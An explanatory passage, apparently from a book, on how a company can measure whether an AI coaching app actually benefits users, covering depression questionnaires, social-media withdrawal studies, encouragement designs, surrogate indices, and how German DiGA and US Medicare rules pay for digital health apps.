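A company can find out whether its AI coach helps by asking users how they are, testing what they can do, or changing how much they use the coach. These methods cost more than counting messages, and most take weeks or months, but a few hundred randomly chosen users are often enough to give a useful answer.

### Questionnaires and tests

The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, has nine questions about the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. It is free and takes a few minutes. Paying 300 new users $20 each to fill it in twice, when they join and eight weeks later, would cost $6,000. A language exam costs more per person, and learners may need months of practice before it can detect any progress.

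A lower depression score doesn't show that the coach caused the improvement. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would improve anyway. Suppose a woman's score drifts between 8 and 16 over the year, and she installs the coach when it reaches 16. Two months later it will probably be lower even if the coach does nothing. To allow for this, the company can give the coach to a random half of new users immediately and make the others wait eight weeks, then compare the two groups' scores at the end of the wait.

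Skill tests can also mislead when a language app's staff write them from the app's own sentences. Learners may do well on such a test and still struggle to follow a conversation in a café in Madrid. An outside exam avoids this problem, as long as the app doesn't start drilling people for it.

### Asking people later whether they are glad

The company can ask users a month later whether they would rather have spent more, less, or the same amount of time with the coach. This costs almost nothing and can reveal regret that a rating given right after a conversation would miss. But a user may judge the month by her streak, as Fay did with her Polish, and she can't know how the month would have gone without the coach.

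How much people say a product is worth to them also depends on the alternative they have in mind. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students in 2023 about giving up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to stop if everyone else kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have the other students at their college stop along with them. A survey that asked only about quitting alone would have made TikTok look valuable to students who would have preferred that everyone quit. Leaderboards and streaks shared with friends could create a milder version of the same problem.

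### Taking the product away

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, reports the best-known withdrawal experiment. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the researchers studied 1,661 Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less. They paid a randomly chosen group to do so and compared that group with the rest.

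Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about the news and used Facebook less for weeks after the experiment. A simple comparison of heavy and light users would have suggested a much larger effect on well-being.

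About 80% of those who deactivated Facebook said the break had been good for them. Yet before the experiment, the median user had wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. People's choices, later judgments and measured well-being were therefore inconsistent, and a company that had collected only one of the three would have missed the inconsistency.

A larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with more than 35,000 users, found smaller effects. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04.

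Withdrawal experiments are expensive. Paying 500 people $102 each costs $51,000, and the results take at least as long as the break. The experiments also leave out people who would refuse to stop at that price, who may benefit most. Taking a mental health app away from someone who relies on it could be dangerous, so a waiting list for new users is usually the better design. If the company only wants to measure the effect of its streak, it can hide the counter from a random half of users and leave everything else in place.

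### Prompting a random half to use it more

Withdrawal measures what the whole product does, but the company may want to know whether an extra session helps. It can't force people to have sessions. It can, however, send prompts to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves. Researchers call this a randomised encouragement design:

effect of one more weekly session = difference in average outcome / difference in average weekly sessions

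Suppose the prompted users average five sessions a week and the others three. After two months, the prompted users' symptom scores are 0.3 points lower. The estimated benefit is 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 points for each extra weekly session.

The comparison has to include prompted users who ignored every message, because comparing only those who responded with everyone else would again compare motivated people with less motivated ones. The estimate applies to people whose use changes because of a prompt, and may be wrong for devoted users who would have come back anyway. The estimate also relies on the prompts not driving anyone away from the coach.

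The method fails if the prompts themselves affect mood. Suppose receiving the message "We're thinking of you today" lowers symptom scores by 0.2 points, whether or not the person opens the coach. The extra sessions then account for only 0.1 of the 0.3 points, or 0.05 points each, and the company's estimate is three times too high. If the prompts instead irritate people and raise symptom scores by 0.1 points, the sessions must have lowered scores by 0.4 points, or 0.2 points each, and the company's estimate is too low.

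The company can reduce this risk by writing dull prompts. It can also send the same messages to a random half of the people who have uninstalled the coach. These people no longer use the coach, so if their mood changes, the messages themselves are affecting it.

Prompts are easy to send, but the experiment needs many users. If symptom scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a difference of 0.3 points is only 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 4,400 people in each half of the experiment. Weak prompts also make the estimate less precise, because the difference in symptoms is divided by the number of sessions the prompts add. If they add only 0.2 sessions a week, any error in the symptom difference is multiplied by five, so a chance difference of 0.1 points looks like an effect of half a point for each extra weekly session.

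### Combining early signals

Some benefits take so long to appear that the company will have changed the product before the results arrive. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed a way to shorten the wait. Researchers use older data, where they know the long-term outcome, to fit a formula that predicts it from several early measurements. In a new experiment, they collect only the early measurements and compare the predicted outcomes for the treatment and control groups.

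For the coach, the formula might be

predicted improvement after six months = 1 + 0.5 × early fall in symptoms + 0.3 × exposure exercises + 0.02 × days of use

with all three measurements taken in the first few weeks. Suppose users of a new version improve by 2.0 points early on instead of 1.6, do three exercises instead of two, and open the coach on 9 days instead of 12. The predicted gain from the new version is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.44 points. A team that looked only at days of use would have rejected it.

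Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. With employment data from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with smaller standard errors than they got from the full nine years of data.

The index is still a surrogate endpoint, so it is misleading if the new version helps or harms people in ways the early measurements miss, or if the formula comes from data on users unlike the current ones. Researchers must still measure the six-month outcome at least once to fit the formula, but they can then use the formula in many experiments.

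Netflix researchers compared predictions based on 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 A/B tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were improvements by day 63. The long-term outcome was also a Netflix business measure. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for predicting loneliness or depression.

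### How Germany pays for health apps

Germany has begun to set the price of health apps using direct measures of benefit as well as measures of use. Doctors and psychotherapists there can prescribe approved apps, known as DiGA, to about 73 million people with statutory health insurance, according to *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?* by BfArM, the federal institute that regulates medical devices. BfArM lists apps after examining evidence that they improve patients' health or help them manage their illness, and can list an app provisionally while its maker collects that evidence. By December 2025, makers had submitted 240 applications and withdrawn 127 of them. Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) reported that the directory held 62 apps in October 2026, 30 of them for mental health.

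For a permanent listing, makers must provide a comparative study, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. New rules now add monitoring of ordinary patients after the listing. They appear in the federal law gazette, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), and take effect in stages:

| Measure | What makers collect | First report due |
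|---|---|---|
| Use | Minutes and sessions per week, and how many patients stop early | April 15, 2027 |
| Satisfaction | Five ratings from 0 to 10, halfway through the prescription | April 15, 2028 |
| General health | One question near the end, comparing health now with health before treatment | April 15, 2028 |
| Condition-specific health | A validated questionnaire at the start and near the end | April 15, 2029 |

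Makers have recorded use since July 2026. For apps that patients use for more than 90 days, the measurements cover the first 90.

From January 2026, German law also requires at least 20% of the price to depend on performance. Arnold, Hasse and colleagues (2025), in *Stellschrauben für erfolgreiche Governance-Strukturen bei DiGA*, list the statute's three measures of success: use, satisfaction and patient-reported health. They point out that the statute doesn't specify how to weigh them. The ordinance doesn't either, and it contains no formula for converting them into euros. Each maker therefore negotiates the terms with the national association of health insurers as part of the price negotiations, and an arbitration board settles disputes.

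The makers' association SVDGV (2026) puts the average price of an app at about €220, so the performance part would be at least €44. As the table shows, the new reports will contain only one of the three measures, use, between April 2027 and April 2028. If a price agreement relies on those reports, the performance part will depend on use alone for that year.

### The incentive to raise minutes

Suppose an agreement pays the €44 only if patients average 30 minutes a week. The maker could earn it with better exercises, but also with a streak, slower videos or a daily quiz. If the agreement instead compares actual use with recommended use, the maker could also lower the recommended minutes, because makers state that figure themselves and can change it later, though they have to justify it.

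The definition of stopping early creates similar incentives. For a prescription of 90 days or more, a patient counts as having stopped after three weeks without use, even if she comes back later. Someone who opens the app for ten seconds every twentieth day never counts as having stopped. Dana, who recovered after six sessions, would be counted as stopping early. The ordinance's data form lists patients who continue to the end under the heading "Erfolg der Nutzung", or "success of use".

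Arnold and colleagues suggest comparing each patient's use of an app with a personal treatment plan and having an outside body evaluate the results. In their example of a migraine app, the plan would start from how often the patient usually has attacks, and the app may do its job if it helps during one attack a month.

The usage figures still have some value, because without them an insurer can't tell whether patients ever open an app it has paid for in full. Makers must also report medians, quartiles and the week people stop using the app, so that heavy use by a few people can't hide the fact that many others left.

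The final rules improve on an early draft by requiring makers to report average minutes of use both with and without patients who have stopped using the app. The health ministry's December 2024 draft, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2024), left those patients out of the average. If 60 of 100 patients use an app for 50 minutes a week and the other 40 have stopped, the average is 50 minutes without those 40 and 30 minutes with them.

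### Who answers a voluntary questionnaire?

Patients may decline the questions on satisfaction and health, and makers may remind them only once. The standard questions also appear inside the app, so people who have stopped using it are unlikely to see them.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive an app, and 400 of them improve. Half of those who improved answer the health question, but only a tenth of the other 600 do. The maker receives 200 + 60 = 260 answers, of which 77% report an improvement, although the true share is 40%. The maker must report the response rate, here 26%. A careful reader would be wary of a rate that low, but couldn't tell from it how far the result is off, or in which direction. Makers must also give results that account for people who stopped or didn't answer, but the ordinance doesn't specify how to score people who didn't answer.

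The general health question is also weak because it asks patients to compare their health with how it was before treatment, which they may not remember accurately after three months. The condition-specific questionnaires will be better because patients answer them at both the start and the end. Neither method has a comparison group, so recovery that would have happened without treatment will count as success.

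Insurers and makers, who usually disagree about prices, jointly opposed the scheme. In GKV-Spitzenverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 33a SGB V* (2025), the insurers' association and eleven industry associations asked for both the measurements and the 20% rule to be dropped. They argued that voluntary surveys would produce distorted data and a lot of paperwork. Their criticism of the surveys is sound, but both sides also have an interest in negotiating prices without published figures.

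The paperwork may be lighter than they suggest. The ministry's 2024 draft estimated that industry would spend €183,000 once and then €57,000 a year, or about €1,000 a year for each of the 56 apps in the directory at the time. It also estimated that patients would spend 35,000 hours a year answering questions. Makers may find the real costs higher than the ministry forecast.

A July 2026 law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) keeps the 20% rule but adds volume discounts from January 2027. The discount is at least 2% for an app with more than 3,000 prescriptions filled in a year, and at least 30% for one with more than 100,000. SVDGV, an association of app makers, had objected that under the draft, an app that attracted more patients by being better would lose part of its reward. That is a fair point about incentives, although app makers would be expected to oppose a discount.

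### How Medicare pays

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has paid for some digital mental health treatment since January 2025. It pays a clinician once per course of treatment for supplying the product and teaching the patient to use it. The clinician can also bill for time spent managing the treatment each month, in 20-minute blocks, but must communicate with the patient at least once that month. The product needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration and must support a treatment plan that the clinician oversees, so an ordinary wellness chatbot doesn't qualify.

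These payments don't depend on the patient's minutes, satisfaction or symptoms. Medicare therefore gives companies less reason than Germany does to lengthen sessions, but it doesn't reward them for better results either. The main safeguards are the evidence needed for clearance and a clinician who can notice that the product isn't helping. But the clinician has an incentive to record 20 minutes of work, which could mean adjusting a patient's exercises or just looking at a dashboard.

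Medicare is also trying payment by results. Its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 with a July 2026 start date, pays organisations to manage chronic conditions using technology, but pays in full only if enough patients reach health targets. For depression and anxiety, the targets use symptom questionnaires. This ties payment much more closely to benefit, but also gives organisations a reason to enrol people who are likely to recover anyway.

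### A test for any gate

The invented coach's company can run its own experiment to find out whether to keep requiring 100 points to unlock the weekly plan, which it couldn't learn from any of these payment rules.

Before looking at any data, the company should define the benefit it expects, such as a fall in PHQ-9 scores eight weeks after joining. If it chooses the measure afterwards, it can pick whichever one makes the gate look good.

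The next step is to check the points against that measure in about 300 users, including people who have left, before the points unlock anything. With 300 people, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, the average in trials of mental health apps. If it finds a correlation of 0.16, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.27. A correlation that weak is a poor basis for deciding what users can unlock.

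Even a strong correlation would not justify the gate, because people with high scores might have already improved and may need the plan least. The justification depends on whether the plan would help people above 100 points more than people below, and whether the wait motivates anyone to do something helpful.

To test this, the company randomly assigns new users to gated or open access and compares the PHQ-9 scores of everyone in the two groups, including people who never reach 100 points. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations with 80% power, each group needs about

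n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For d = 0.2, that comes to about 390. If a fifth of users won't answer the second questionnaire, the company should invite about 490 for each group.

The gate makes no difference to people who would pass it on the first day. If half of all users would pass that soon, and the plan improves the others' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference between the two trial groups is 0.1. Detecting that takes about 1,570 people in each group. A smaller trial might find no significant difference even though the gate was keeping a useful plan from half the users. With 390 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the company should decide before the trial how large a harm it is willing to miss.

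A trial can compare open access to a plan with a gate that requires users to earn points first. The trial can be more informative if it records all users' points for two weeks before assigning the users to groups. If low scorers do better with open access than with the gate, the gate is shutting out people whom the plan would help. If only high scorers benefit from the plan, the gate has some justification.

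The company should repeat both the correlation check and the trial a few months later, with new users who have had time to learn the rules from forums and friends. Two samples of 300 have only about a 50% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.16 to zero, and an 80% chance takes about 600 people each time. A cluster of users who stop just above 100 points is a warning sign that is easier to spot. These users may have worked honestly towards the plan or sent junk messages like Ana's, and the company can find out which by reading a sample of their conversations and checking whether their symptoms improved.
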